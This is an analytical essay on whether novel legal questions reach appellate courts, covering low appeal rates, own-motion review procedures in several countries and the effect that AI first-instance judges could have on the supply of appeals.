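China set up internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou in 2017 and 2018 for disputes such as online shopping and copyright claims. According to China Justice Observer, the Supreme People's Court reported that the courts had concluded 88,401 cases by the end of October 2019 and that up to 98% of the parties accepted the first judgment and did not appeal. China Justice Observer gives a similar figure, 98.3% of cases, for the Beijing court's first year.

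If 2% of the 88,401 cases went to appeal, there would be nearly 1,800 appeals. A court system with that many cases can give its appellate judges plenty of disputes even at a very low appeal rate.

But the official figure has several weaknesses. The appeal rate among the losers of contested cases could be well over 2%, because the count may include winners and settled cases. The Beijing court heard 95.2% of its cases under a simplified procedure for straightforward disputes, and even an ordinary court might have had few appeals in such cases. The Supreme People's Court presented the 98% as evidence of quality but did not compare it with the rate for similar disputes in other courts. The figures are also seven years old, and there seems to be no comparable newer count.

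### The European Union's platforms

The European Union's ODR platform passed consumers' complaints about online purchases to the trader and, if both sides agreed, on to an approved dispute body. It did not decide disputes itself. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), traders responded positively to only 2% of complaints, or about 200 cases a year across the Union. That implies about 10,000 complaints a year.

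The European Commission's *Joint ADR ODR Application Report 2023* (2023) repeats an earlier finding that most of the other traders ignored the complaint or offered to settle outside the platform. Consumers whose complaints were ignored still had an unresolved dispute, but those offered a settlement may have been satisfied, so the 2% figure measures traders' willingness to take part more than consumers' satisfaction. Consumers kept their right to sue, but the platform did not record how many did.

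The platform stopped taking complaints in March 2025 and closed that July. The EU regulation required all case data to be deleted by the time it closed, so researchers can no longer use those records to find out what happened to people whose complaints were never resolved there.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user whose post a social network removes can challenge the removal before an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, but the body's decision does not bind the platform, and either side can still go to court. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in 2025 that it had made about 1,500 decisions and overturned the platform's decision in roughly three-quarters of them. That share includes default decisions made because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so it does not reliably measure how often platforms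 make mistakes. There appears to be no EU-wide count of users who later sued.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions on content. Users can appeal to the board for free, but only after going through Meta's own appeals process. In 2022 the board received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions, about one for every 100,000 appeals. Its members choose difficult cases that could affect many other users. Meta has promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts, but it can reject the board's advice on its general rules.

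Like the US Supreme Court, which can choose from thousands of petitions, the board has many cases to choose from, although it is not a court and its decisions are not law. British Columbia's judges had only 33 applications. The board's members, by contrast, cannot read a million appeals, so an important question may never reach them if nobody notices it.

### Satisfaction, small stakes or obstruction?

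Evidence from British Columbia suggests that the cost and limits of going to court explain more of the low rate than satisfaction does. The amount at stake probably matters too. In motor vehicle injury disputes, where claims can be worth up to C$50,000, parties filed seven applications for review in the year to March 2025, compared with 67 final decisions, a rate of about 10%. But seven is a small number, and lawyers are more common in these cases, which may also affect the rate.

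Small stakes and obstruction are hard to separate as reasons why disputes don't reach court, because a flat fee burdens small claims most, as Britain's employment tribunal fees did. A fee can obstruct claims even if nobody intended it to.

The tribunal's surveys cannot show that losers are satisfied. In 2024/25, 80% of respondents felt the tribunal had treated them fairly, but only 4% of those invited replied, and 71% of respondents were applicants. The tribunal also surveyed people while preparing their cases for a final decision, before they knew whether they had won. Its *Participant Survey* (2026) for June had 41 responses.

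A better survey would ask losing parties whether they thought the decision was wrong, whether they knew they could challenge it, and, if they didn't, why not. A random audit, like the one of Medicare Advantage denials, could also find errors that losing parties had not noticed.

An experiment would separate the explanations more clearly. The province could waive the court fees for a random half of losing parties and send some of them a plain explanation of how to apply. Applications would rise if the fee or a lack of information had stopped people from applying, but would not change much if they had been satisfied. Judges could then see whether any additional cases raised new legal questions.

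## Can courts review decisions that nobody has appealed?

Lower fees and clearer explanations bring new questions to an appellate court only if a losing party appeals. Some legal systems also let a court or an official start a review without an appeal, which lawyers call own-motion review. In some procedures the reviewing body can change the result for the parties, while in others it can only correct the law for later cases.

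| Procedure | Who starts the review | What triggers it | Can it change the parties' result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal in the interest of the law (France, Netherlands) | Law officer at the supreme court | A doubtful ruling that no ordinary appeal has tested | No |
| Attorney General's reference (England and Wales) | Attorney General | An acquittal that raised a point of law | No |
| Leading decision (Germany) | Federal Court of Justice | An appeal that affects many other cases, if the parties end it early | No |
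| Death sentences (most US states that have them) | Automatic | The sentence | Yes |
| Courts-martial (United States) | Automatic | A sentence above a set level | Yes |
| Social Security Appeals Council (United States) | The agency | A random or selective sample, or a referral | Yes |
| Quality review of veterans' claims (United States) | The agency | A random sample | Yes, if the judge corrects the decision |
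| Adjudication supervision (China) | Courts or prosecutors | An error in a final judgment | Yes |

Germany's procedure does need a party to appeal first, but the court can rule even if that party then gives up.

### Appeals in the interest of the law

In France, the senior law officer at the Court of Cassation can ask the court to quash a civil decision that breaks the law, if neither party challenged it in time or if it has taken effect. Rudloff (1991), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Lois constitutionnelles*, a report for the French Senate, explains that the parties cannot use the new ruling to escape the old decision. He found only two such appeals in the previous three years. There seems to be no recent count.

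One of these appeals produced a leading ruling on surrogacy. A woman had borne a child for a couple, using the husband's sperm, and in 1990 the Paris Court of Appeal let the wife adopt the child. The couple had what they wanted and no reason to appeal. In May 1991 the Court of Cassation quashed the decision "purely in the interest of the law". It held that surrogacy agreements were unlawful and that the adoption had been an abuse, but it left the adoption in place. University of Texas School of Law's *Procureur-général v. Cassation* (1991), a translation of the judgment with notes, records that the Civil Code later declared such agreements void.

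The Netherlands has a similar procedure and publishes better figures. In 2025, the procurator general at the Hoge Raad, the Dutch supreme court, received 37 requests for such an appeal and refused 30. The procurator general brought eight appeals that year, down from twelve in 2024. The most common reason for refusal was that the case raised no legal question that needed clarifying. These appeals are a tiny part of the office's work, which also included 1,389 advisory opinions in 2025.

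Some of the Dutch cases could hardly have reached the court any other way. In one, an appeal court ran a pilot in which an experienced court lawyer questioned witnesses in place of a judge. The prosecution and the defence had to agree to this beforehand, so neither was likely to complain. The Hoge Raad held in 2025 that the practice had no proper basis in law. In another, the parents of a baby who died within hours of birth in 1981 wanted a birth certificate, and a registrar asked a court to order one. The court granted the request, but the Hoge Raad later held that a registrar had no right to make it.

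The procedure can also be fast. In 2022 it emerged that several appeal judges had taken their oath on a form meant for civil servants, which put their past cases in doubt. The Hoge Raad ruled within six weeks. The official can drop the matter if an ordinary appeal settles the question first, as happened in 2025 with a question about whether one lawsuit can cover several years of a tenant's service charges.

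### The Attorney General's references

In England and Wales, the prosecution generally cannot appeal against a jury's acquittal, so a judge's legal mistake in the defendant's favour might never reach a higher court. Section 36 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1972* therefore lets the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, ask the Court of Appeal for its opinion on a point of law from the trial. The acquittal stands whatever the court decides.

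Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, reports at least 56 such opinions from 1972 to November 2001, or about two a year. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service suggests using references for short but important points that need a quick answer, before a possible mistake spreads to other courts.

An Attorney General's reference decided in 2024 changed the law on protest. In 2020 climate activists threw pink paint at the offices of charities and political parties. Damaging property is not a crime in England if the person honestly believes that the owner would have consented had they known of the damage "and its circumstances". One activist told the jury that the occupiers would have agreed if they had understood the climate emergency, and the jury acquitted her. According to the Court of Appeal's *Attorney General’s Reference On A Point Of Law No. 1 Of 2023* (2024), the Attorney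 General's lawyer argued that trial judges were ruling inconsistently on this defence.

The court held that the "circumstances" of the damage did not include the merits, urgency or importance of the cause, according to The Critic's *Criminal damage remains criminal*. Jegatheeswaran's *Climate protests and juries* (2024) says the ruling limits the defence for protesters but does not abolish it. Without the reference, trial judges could have kept disagreeing until a convicted protester appealed.

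### How German companies avoided rulings

An appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, ends without a ruling if the person who brought it withdraws. A company facing thousands of similar claims could therefore wait until the judges seemed likely to rule against it and then pay the claimant to withdraw.

A well-known example comes from the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In early 2019 the BGH was about to hear a car buyer's claim against a dealer over a vehicle with illegal emissions software, but the parties settled and the buyer withdrew his appeal. Unusually, the judges still published their provisional view that the software was a defect. They did not rule on Volkswagen's own liability to buyers until May 2020, more than four years after the scandal broke, when tens of thousands of claims were waiting.

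A law in force since October 2024 aims to end this tactic, as Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, explains. It works in four steps:

1. An appeal on a point of law reaches the BGH, and either the other side replies or a month passes after it receives the grounds of appeal.
2. The BGH may then designate the appeal for a leading decision if it raises legal questions that matter to many other cases. From a group of similar appeals, it should choose one that raises a wide range of open questions.
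3. Lower courts may pause their own cases on the same questions.
4. If the appeal continues, the BGH gives an ordinary judgment. If the parties end it, the BGH answers the questions anyway, as guidance for lower courts and with no effect on the parties.

Designation removes much of the reason to buy off a claimant. In the earlier example, the insurer stood to lose $40,000 on its other claims if a court ruled against it. After designation, the insurer could settle the homeowner's $4,000 claim, but the court would still rule on the issue.

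On 31 October 2024, a day after the law's publication, the BGH designated its first case, a claim by a Facebook user whose personal data strangers had scraped (collected automatically) from the site. Claimants had withdrawn similar appeals earlier that autumn before the court could hear them. The BGH listed the questions it would answer if this appeal also ended early, according to *Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren* (2025), an editorial in a German competition-law journal.

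The BGH never had to use the new power because the parties continued. On 18 November it gave an ordinary judgment, holding that losing control of one's data can be enough for compensation. Designating the case may have discouraged a settlement, but one case is not enough to show this.

SZA (2024), another law firm, reported an expectation of about 25 leading decisions a year, each of which might speed up about 2,000 cases at first instance, or 50,000 cases a year in total. No public count of later designations seems to exist, so it is unclear how close the BGH has come to 25 a year by 2026, or whether it has yet ruled in a case that the parties abandoned.

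The law also leaves two gaps, because a company can still settle at first instance or in the weeks before the BGH may designate the appeal. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, wanted the BGH to be able to designate a case even after it had ended, which would have closed the second gap. Bitkom (2023), an association of digital companies, thought the draft law already went too far, because ruling after a case had ended would strain, and perhaps break, the principle that the parties control a civil lawsuit. Bitkom also doubted that the procedure would save much time, because a suitable case must first reach the BGH.

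### Automatic review in the United States

Most American states with the death penalty require an appellate court to review every death sentence. Arkansas had no such rule in 1989, when Ronald Simmons refused to appeal his sentence. Another prisoner on death row, Jonas Whitmore, tried to appeal for him. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that Whitmore had no right to do so, and the state executed Simmons that year.

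Automatic review can bring major questions of law before a court. In *People v. Anderson* (1972), an automatic appeal, California's Supreme Court struck down the state's death penalty, though voters restored it the same year. But nearly everyone sentenced to death wants to appeal, so the court would probably have heard most of these questions without automatic review.

The military system probably adds more such reviews. A military appeals court reviews a court-martial automatically if the sentence includes death, a punitive discharge or at least two years' confinement. The accused can give up this review except in death cases. Anyone who doesn't give it up gets a free lawyer. The review happens even after a guilty plea, which in a civilian court would rule out most legal arguments on appeal.

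Both procedures select cases by the severity of the sentence, which is a poor guide to whether the law is unsettled. A similar rule for civil claims would send the largest ones to a higher court, but not a dispute over a 300-euro deposit.

### Samples of decisions

Agencies that decide huge numbers of claims can review a sample of their decisions. The Social Security Appeals Council is the last stage of review inside the agency that pays American disability benefits. It can take up a case within 60 days of a judge's decision even if nobody has appealed. It finds these cases through random samples, selective samples based on features that suggest a problem, and referrals from other parts of the agency.

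These reviews catch mistakes in the claimant's favour, which would otherwise stand because the claimant is satisfied and the agency does not appeal its own judges' decisions. The agency told Congress that the Council examined about 3,700 favourable decisions in fiscal year 2011 and acted on roughly a fifth of them, so a decision that nobody appeals may still be doubtful. But the Council's rulings ordinarily set no precedent, and a claimant who thought she had won can lose her benefit.

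Sampling can also put pressure on judges. In the early 1980s the agency concentrated its reviews on judges who approved the most claims. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal court criticised this for creating an atmosphere of tension and unfairness. The agency's rules now forbid choosing a case because of who decided it.

The best test of sampled review comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides claims for veterans' benefits. For many years, staff checked a random sample of decisions, about one in twenty in ordinary cases, before the Board issued them, and the judge could correct any errors they found. Because the selection was random, any later difference between checked and unchecked decisions should be due to the checking.

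Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus used this in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), with data on more than 500,000 cases. They found that quality review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court above reversed the Board's decisions or sent them back.

They blame the programme's design. The Board also used the reviews to report an accuracy rate, which gave it a reason to count few errors. It reported that more than 90% of its decisions were accurate, while the court found fault with most of those it reviewed. Part of that gap must be a selection effect, since veterans do not appeal at random. But selection cannot explain why decisions the Board had checked did no better on appeal than unchecked ones. Checking a sample is of little use if the reviewers overlook the kinds of error that a higher court would correct.

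### How many novel disputes would a sample catch?

Suppose a tribunal makes 500,000 rulings a year and 1% of them, or 5,000, involve novel disputes. A random sample of 2,000 rulings would contain 20 of these on average. If reviewers were ten times better than chance at picking out novel disputes, their sample would contain 200, and they would still miss the other 4,800.

Missing a ruling matters less if the same question comes up in many others. The chance of catching a question at least once is

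1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

where n is the number of rulings that raise it and s is the chance that any one of them is in the sample. With random selection, s is 0.4%. With selection ten times better than chance, it is 4%.

| Rulings that raise the question | Chance of catching it, random sample | Chance of catching it, better selection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 18% | 87% |
| 500 | 87% | Almost 100% |

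A random sample would probably include a dispute about a cleaning fee that appears in 500 disputes, but would almost certainly miss a question that arises in only five. Both estimates assume that reviewers recognise a novel question when they read one, which the veterans' programme gives reason to doubt.

It is also difficult to choose decisions for review more effectively than by random selection. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a legal question needs review, and it helped to justify the English reference on protest. If one program made all 500,000 rulings, it might answer the same question the same way every time, so this sign would presumably disappear. Reviewers would need other signs, such as a contract clause that has not appeared before.

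### What wide powers to reopen cases cost

Courts and prosecutors in China have much wider powers to reopen cases than any of the law officers in Europe. Under a procedure called adjudication supervision, a court president who finds a definite error in one of the court's final judgments can ask its adjudication committee to reopen the case. Higher courts can order a retrial, and prosecutors can force one by lodging a protest. In civil cases a party usually has six months to apply for a retrial, but the courts and prosecutors have no comparable deadline.

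The procedure can correct terrible mistakes. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court acquitted Nie Shubin of rape and murder, 21 years after his execution. But the procedure can also work against a defendant. In August 2003 an appeal court in Liaoning province spared the life of Liu Yong, a gang leader, partly because it could not rule out that the police had tortured confessions out of the defendants. After a public outcry, the Supreme People's Court reopened the case itself and sentenced him to death that December, and the authorities executed him the same day.

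If officials can always reopen a case, the winner can never fully rely on the result, whether the case concerns a prison sentence or the ownership of a flat. Losing parties also have a reason to keep lobbying officials after their appeals have failed. European law officers avoid both problems by leaving the result unchanged, but the person harmed by the mistake then gets nothing. For example, if a court held in this way that fixed cleaning fees were unlawful, later tenants would benefit, but the tenant whose case raised the question would not get the 300 euros back.

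### Who argues, who chooses and who pays?

When no party has appealed, there may be nobody to argue the other side. The Hoge Raad's 2025 report describes three decided cases in detail, and the court agreed with the procurator general in all three. The procurator general may have chosen cases well, or the judges may have heard too little opposing argument.

Paying a lawyer to argue the other side would reduce the problem. In the English protest case, the court heard the Attorney General's lawyers, lawyers for the acquitted activist, and an independent advocate whose view differed from both. The advocate accepted that the climate cause could be one of the "circumstances" but thought the arguments about climate change were too remote. The arrangement still depended partly on goodwill, because the Act has not reimbursed an acquitted person's legal costs in the Court of Appeal since 2012, and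 one of the activist's lawyers worked for free.

The Constitution limits American federal courts to real disputes and forbids advisory opinions, so they could not copy the French or English procedure. Some states, however, let prosecutors appeal on a question of law after an acquittal.

Officials' control over which questions the court hears is harder to fix. The Attorney General is a member of the government and can only refer acquittals, so the references raise questions on which the prosecution lost. The reference that preceded the protest case also arose from a protest, in which a statue was damaged. ICLR's *Attorney General’s Reference (No 1 of 2022)* (2022) notes that the Attorney General's arguments there differed from the prosecution's at trial.

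The Dutch procurator general is independent of the prosecution service, and a standing committee helps suggest questions. Even so, Van Oven (1999) complained in a Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Van Oven c.s*, that nobody could tell how the procurator general chose cases, because there was no systematic reporting. The annual reports now give the number of refusals and the main reason for them. Choosing cases at random would remove the procurator general's discretion, but would find far fewer novel disputes for the same effort.

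The hours of work needed for each novel dispute depend mainly on how well the reviewers choose which rulings to read. Suppose it takes three hours to read each of the 2,000 rulings in the sample, and a lawyer on each side needs 20 hours to argue each novel dispute. A random sample would take 6,000 hours of reading and 800 hours of argument, or 340 hours per novel dispute. A sample with ten times as many novel disputes would take 6,000 hours of reading and 8,000 hours of argument, or 70 hours per dispute. The appellate judges would then have 200 extra cases to decide, 25 times as many as the Dutch procurator general brought in 2025.

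## Would enough novel disputes reach human judges above automated first-instance rulings?

Reviewing samples of automated rulings takes so many hours that a human-only appellate tier would still depend mainly on losing parties to bring it novel disputes. The number they brought would depend on how many disputes the software decided, what share were novel, and how often the losers appealed. Legal scholars have argued for years about whether AI judges would stop the law from developing, but they have mostly discussed how software and judges would treat a case and said little about which cases would reach human judges.

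### AI judges and legal change

In *Cyborg Justice* (2019), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof gives the fullest account of how the law could stop developing. Crootof warns of "technological–legal lock-in" in systems where software and human judges share the work. Once programmers have translated a rule into code, bureaucratic habit and lobbying can make the code as hard to change as a statute. Software trained on old decisions also keeps repeating them unless somebody pays to retrain it.

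Crootof doubts that the human judges in such a system would correct this. They may trust the software too much or lose the skill to question it. They are also meant to step in only for unusual cases, but a change in social values can make thousands of ordinary rulings look unfair at once.

The law professor Eugene Volokh is much less worried. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that people should judge an AI by its output rather than how it works. He proposes a blind contest in which a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases. If a panel of experts finds the program's opinions at least as persuasive as the average judge's, he considers the program good enough to replace a judge, even one who develops the law.

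Volokh would keep the law up to date by having human evaluators choose new AI judges every three years. For the most controversial questions, he suggests that an all-human council could choose which of the AI supreme court's decisions to review. He adds in a footnote that other appeals may become unnecessary, since much the same program would be checking its own work. Under his scheme, the law would change mainly when the evaluators picked a new judge. But the evaluators would still need to know which questions to test it on, and today judges learn of such questions largely from appeals.

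Volokh presented all this as a thought experiment, but the lawyer Jeffrey Ehrlich now treats part of it as fact. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026), he writes that generative AI can read the briefs in an appeal and competently draft an opinion, and that overburdened courts will probably find this irresistible. This is a practitioner's assessment, and a blind contest of the kind Volokh proposed would test AI's ability more strictly.

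In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman contrast "equitable justice", which relies on a judge's discretion and moral judgement, with "codified justice", which relies on standard rules. They expect the public and the legal profession to value codified justice more because AI makes it cheap. A review in the online law journal Jotwell draws out a further worry from their article, that decisions based on data may limit how far the rules can evolve.

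One response they propose is to divide labour between human and AI judges, and a human-only appellate tier is a version of that. They warn that each response has its own difficulties and think the most promising step is for governments to help shape the market for AI justice. If they are right about values, the appeal rate could fall over time, because a tenant who has come to expect standard answers may not see them as unfair.

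*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) describes three ways to prove that a robot judge is more accurate than a human one. First, everyone concerned might agree that it is, as they do about the radar system that calls balls and strikes in baseball, where human umpires get about 8% of calls wrong. Second, people might accept that the robot follows a more reliable process, for instance by reproducing what a majority of qualified judges would decide. Third, a test could compare how well the robot and the human match the decisions that human judges reach on appeal.

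The matching test needs a steady supply of human appellate decisions to compare with the software's rulings. If few tenants appeal over cleaning fees, there are few decisions to compare, and the cases that reach the higher court are not a random sample. Software could then score well on the test while being wrong about questions that people don't appeal. In a novel dispute, there is no appellate decision to compare with until someone has appealed.

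In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Scott Schlegel, an appellate judge in Louisiana, argues that when AI has helped with a decision, appellate courts should review everything afresh, including the facts and rulings on evidence. He reasons that nobody can see how the software weighed the evidence or examine the data that shaped it, and asks, "why would we ever give deference to a bot?" He accepts that fresh review would mean more work for appellate courts, but he doesn't estimate how many more people would appeal.

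None of these arguments relies on a figure for the number of appeals. Crootof comes closest to addressing this. In a footnote crediting Solow-Niederman with the point, she suggests that if people can't identify a machine's errors, its decisions may become impossible to appeal, or may create a new ground of appeal. She also cites Susan Morse's work on who complains. People challenge a benefits system for reading the rules too strictly but not too generously, so the agency has a reason to err on the generous side. Robodebt suggests this pressure is weak when few people object.

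### A rough count of novel appeals

The number of novel disputes that reach the appellate court each year is

N = V × q × a

where V is the number of first-instance rulings, q is the share that involve novel disputes, and a is the share of those novel disputes that the loser appeals.

Suppose human judges rule on 100,000 disputes a year, 1% of them are novel, and losers appeal 15% of the novel ones. The appellate court receives 150 novel disputes. Now suppose software replaces those judges. Because a ruling is free and instant, people bring five times as many disputes, but losers appeal only 2% of the novel ones, so the court receives 100.

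To get back to 150, losers would have to appeal 3% of the novel rulings. In general, if the number of novel rulings rises by some factor, the appeal rate can fall by the same factor without reducing the supply. The table uses the second row as a baseline and changes one input at a time.

| Scenario | Rulings | Novel | Appeal rate | Novel appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges decide first | 100,000 | 1% | 15% | 150 |
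| Software decides first | 500,000 | 1% | 2% | 100 |
| Volume only doubles | 200,000 | 1% | 2% | 40 |
| Volume grows tenfold | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 200 |
| The extra disputes are mostly routine | 500,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 40 |
| Fewer losers appeal | 500,000 | 1% | 1% | 50 |
| More losers appeal | 500,000 | 1% | 5% | 250 |

The inputs are invented, but real systems have similar appeal rates. Parties appealed about 15% of the state civil trials in the American survey, and about 2% of final decisions by British Columbia's online tribunal go to court. Claimants appeal about 7% of first decisions on Britain's disability benefit, which are free to appeal. At 7%, 500,000 rulings would produce 350 novel appeals, more than twice the original number. But the British appeals go to a tribunal that cannot set precedent, and very few go further.

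These are also rates for all decisions, but the model depends on the rate for novel ones, which could be higher or lower. Lawyers may be more willing to appeal a novel point, but a tenant without a lawyer may not know that her case raises one.

The share of novel disputes is just as uncertain. Suppose the first 100,000 disputes still include 1,000 novel ones, but the 400,000 that people bring only because the ruling is free include just 1,000 more. The novel share then falls to 0.4%, and losers would have to appeal 7.5% of the rulings in novel disputes for 150 to still reach human judges. On the other hand, small disputes that nobody brought before, such as one over a 300-euro cleaning fee, may raise questions that no court has had the chance to answer.

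### Counting questions instead of appeals

Appellate judges need only one suitable appeal to answer a question, so the number of different questions matters more than the number of appeals. If n losers each appeal independently with probability a, the chance that at least one appeals is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The table assumes that every question comes up five times as often once software makes the first ruling.

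| Times the question arises, before and after | Chance of an appeal before (15%) | Chance after (2%) | Chance after (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 10 | 28% | 18% | 26% |
| 10, then 50 | 80% | 64% | 78% |
| 100, then 500 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Common questions would still reach the appellate court, and the questions it missed would mostly be rare ones. The calculation overestimates the chance that a question reaches the court when the same company is a party to every dispute about it. If a landlord with 500 flats settles with each tenant who threatens to appeal over a lease clause, the judges may never see that clause.

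### The same number of appeals from different people

The number of novel appeals can also stay the same while the mix gets worse. Suppose individuals lose 500 novel disputes and companies lose another 500. With human judges at first instance, each group appeals 15% of its losses, which makes 75 novel appeals from each.

With software, each group loses 2,500 novel disputes. Companies appeal 135 of theirs (5.4%) and individuals appeal 15 (0.6%). The total is still 150, and the overall appeal rate is the 3% needed. But companies now bring nine out of ten novel appeals, and the number from individuals has fallen by 80%.

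The appellate judges would be as busy as before and might notice nothing wrong, but they would mostly hear appeals against rulings that companies disliked and thought they could overturn. If the software misapplied tenancy law in landlords' favour, hardly anyone would appeal. Repeat players already select their appeals this way, and a large fall in appeals by individuals would leave fewer other appeals to offset that selection.

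### Would people accept a machine's ruling?

The appeal rate depends partly on whether losers think the ruling was fair. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, ordinary people rated legal proceedings that differed in whether the judge was human or AI, whether the party got a hearing, and how easy the decision was to interpret. People rated the proceedings with human judges as fairer, a difference the paper calls the human–AI fairness gap.

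The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret, and the researchers think such changes might eliminate it. People preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. They worried less about whether a machine would treat the parties with dignity. This distrust could therefore fade if people came to see machines as accurate.

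In experiments, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people see a legal decision as less legitimate the more an AI contributes to it, but that the source of the data affects their view far more. As Crootof notes, they also found that telling people about the automation, or adding human oversight, kept the AI's role from lowering perceived legitimacy. A human-only appellate tier is a form of human oversight, so its existence might make people more willing to accept the first ruling and less likely to appeal.

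Distrust could also reduce the number of disputes that people bring. In experiments by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, people acknowledged that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Their trust in the algorithm was lowest in emotionally complex cases. If real litigants behaved the same way, the number of disputes might not grow fivefold, and the extra disputes would tend to be dry and technical.

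Winning or losing also strongly affects how fair people think a decision is. In a 2020 experiment, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu told online workers that an algorithm had decided whether they qualified for a better status on the platform. Workers told they had qualified rated the algorithm as fairer, and the result affected ratings more than describing the algorithm as heavily biased against some groups did. Only losers appeal, so average fairness ratings probably overstate how satisfied potential appellants would be.

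All four studies measured opinions or intentions, and none followed losing parties to see who appealed. Actual appeals can differ widely from what people say they would do, as seems to happen with disability claimants who object once and then give up. Fairness also plays a limited role in the appeal condition, since a tenant who feels cheated will still drop a 300-euro claim if the appeal costs 500 euros.

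### AI-written challenges

AI could also make appealing much cheaper. DoNotPay, an early example, began as a chatbot that helped drivers contest parking tickets and later expanded into many other kinds of legal help. Its record is a reason for caution, because in 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that made the company pay $193,000 over its claims to offer an "AI lawyer". Newer services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health use generative AI to draft appeals for American patients whose insurers refused to pay for treatment.

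Such tools aim to reduce the burden that seems to keep most patients from appealing. But AI can't have caused most of the rise in Medicare Advantage appeals between 2019 and 2024, because most of that rise had happened by 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Even a large increase in appeals would do little to develop the law, because neither the insurers nor the independent reviewers who decide these appeals set precedent.

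Federal appeals rose by 11% between 2024 and the year to June 2026. People without lawyers file about half of them and have the most to gain from a free AI drafting tool. But the official counts don't record who used AI, and changes in immigration enforcement or criminal prosecutions could produce a rise of that size. More broadly, Tashea (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*, reviews two decades of investment in legal technology and finds that rigorous evaluations of whether it works are still scarce.

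More is known about the quality of AI legal advice, although the figures go out of date quickly. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which the best specialised legal research tool invented or misdescribed material in 17% of its answers, while GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did so in 43%. Today's models are far stronger, but courts are still dealing with the problem. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases involving AI-invented material listed hundreds, many from people without a lawyer.

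Kieslich and colleagues also asked 50 legal professionals and 50 other citizens, half in the EU and half in the United States, to write scenarios about AI in future legal conflicts. These scenarios show what people hope for and fear, but we can't use them to predict how many people will file. The potential demand is large, since a survey that Kieslich and colleagues cite found that roughly two-thirds of Americans are involved in some kind of legal conflict over a four-year period.

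If AI did make appeals easy, the number of judges could become the bottleneck. Suppose losers appeal 10% of 500,000 rulings, and 500 of those 50,000 appeals involve novel disputes. If the appellate judges can properly consider only 10,000 appeals a year, someone has to choose which ones they hear. Choosing at random would put about 100 novel disputes in front of a judge, no more than with an appeal rate of 2%.

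When American prisoners began to appeal more often, many federal courts had staff lawyers screen the appeals. A court with 50,000 appeals would be tempted to have software do the screening, and the appellate tier would then no longer be entirely human. The software might set aside exactly the arguments that the first-instance software had overlooked.

### Can the loser tell what the software missed?

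Someone has to notice a novel point before anyone can appeal on it. The appeal rate for novel disputes is therefore roughly the share of losers who recognise the point multiplied by the share of that group who appeal. If 10% recognise it and 20% of them appeal, the rate is 2%. Making appeals free could raise it to 10% at most, because the other 90% of losers don't know they have an argument.

A legal choice may be hard to see once it is inside a program. Crootof describes an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which groups of programmers wrote software to enforce a speed limit. For the same driving scenario, programs by groups told to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while programs by groups told to follow the law's intent issued an average of 1.5.

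The programs differed on points such as how far a driver could exceed the limit and whether several violations close together counted as one. A court could reasonably treat each as a question of law. But a driver who received the notice would see only a speed, a limit and a fine, with no sign that a programmer had decided how to count violations. The tenant is in the same position if her ruling says only that the landlord may keep 300 euros for cleaning.

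Written reasons could increase or reduce appeals. If the ruling explains that a fixed fee counts as an "actual loss", the tenant or an adviser can question that step. But Chen and colleagues found that people think interpretable decisions are fairer, so some losers may accept the reasons they are given. Volokh's contest could strengthen this effect, because a program that wins by writing opinions that persuade experts will probably persuade losing tenants too, even when it has answered an open question badly.

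The tenant could also paste the ruling into a chatbot and ask whether she has grounds to appeal. A good chatbot might spot the open question, which would leave her much better off than she is today. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, as Kieslich and colleagues note, so they may find grounds of appeal for people who have none. And if the chatbot runs on the same model as the software that made the ruling, it may miss the same argument.

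Volokh suggests that the state could make its judging programs public, so that an advocacy group could look for novel questions by running its own test cases, without waiting for a litigant. A tenants' association, for example, could enter a hundred cleaning clauses in an afternoon and see how the program treats each one. Volokh acknowledges that a wealthy litigant could also try thousands of versions of its story and submit the one that exploits a flaw in the program.

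His other idea is to leave questions of fact to several independently designed programs, which would have to agree unanimously or by a large majority. If courts also used such a panel for legal questions, disagreement among the programs could help flag novel disputes, much as disagreement among human judges does now. This would work only if the programs differed enough, because programs trained on the same judgments might all give the same answer to a question those judgments leave open.

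### What could raise the number of novel appeals?

Governments could try to increase the supply of novel disputes reaching human judges in several ways, each affecting a different part of the calculation. The entries below are mostly inferred from the model and from human courts and agencies.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Likely effect on the mix of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fees | Willingness to appeal | More appeals of every kind, especially over small sums |
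| Longer time limits | Recognition and willingness | More appeals by people who needed help or learned of a similar case |
| Fresh review of the facts | Willingness, in factual disputes | More appeals, but a smaller share on points of law |
| Published reasons | Recognition | More appeals on points of law, unless the reasons persuade the losers |
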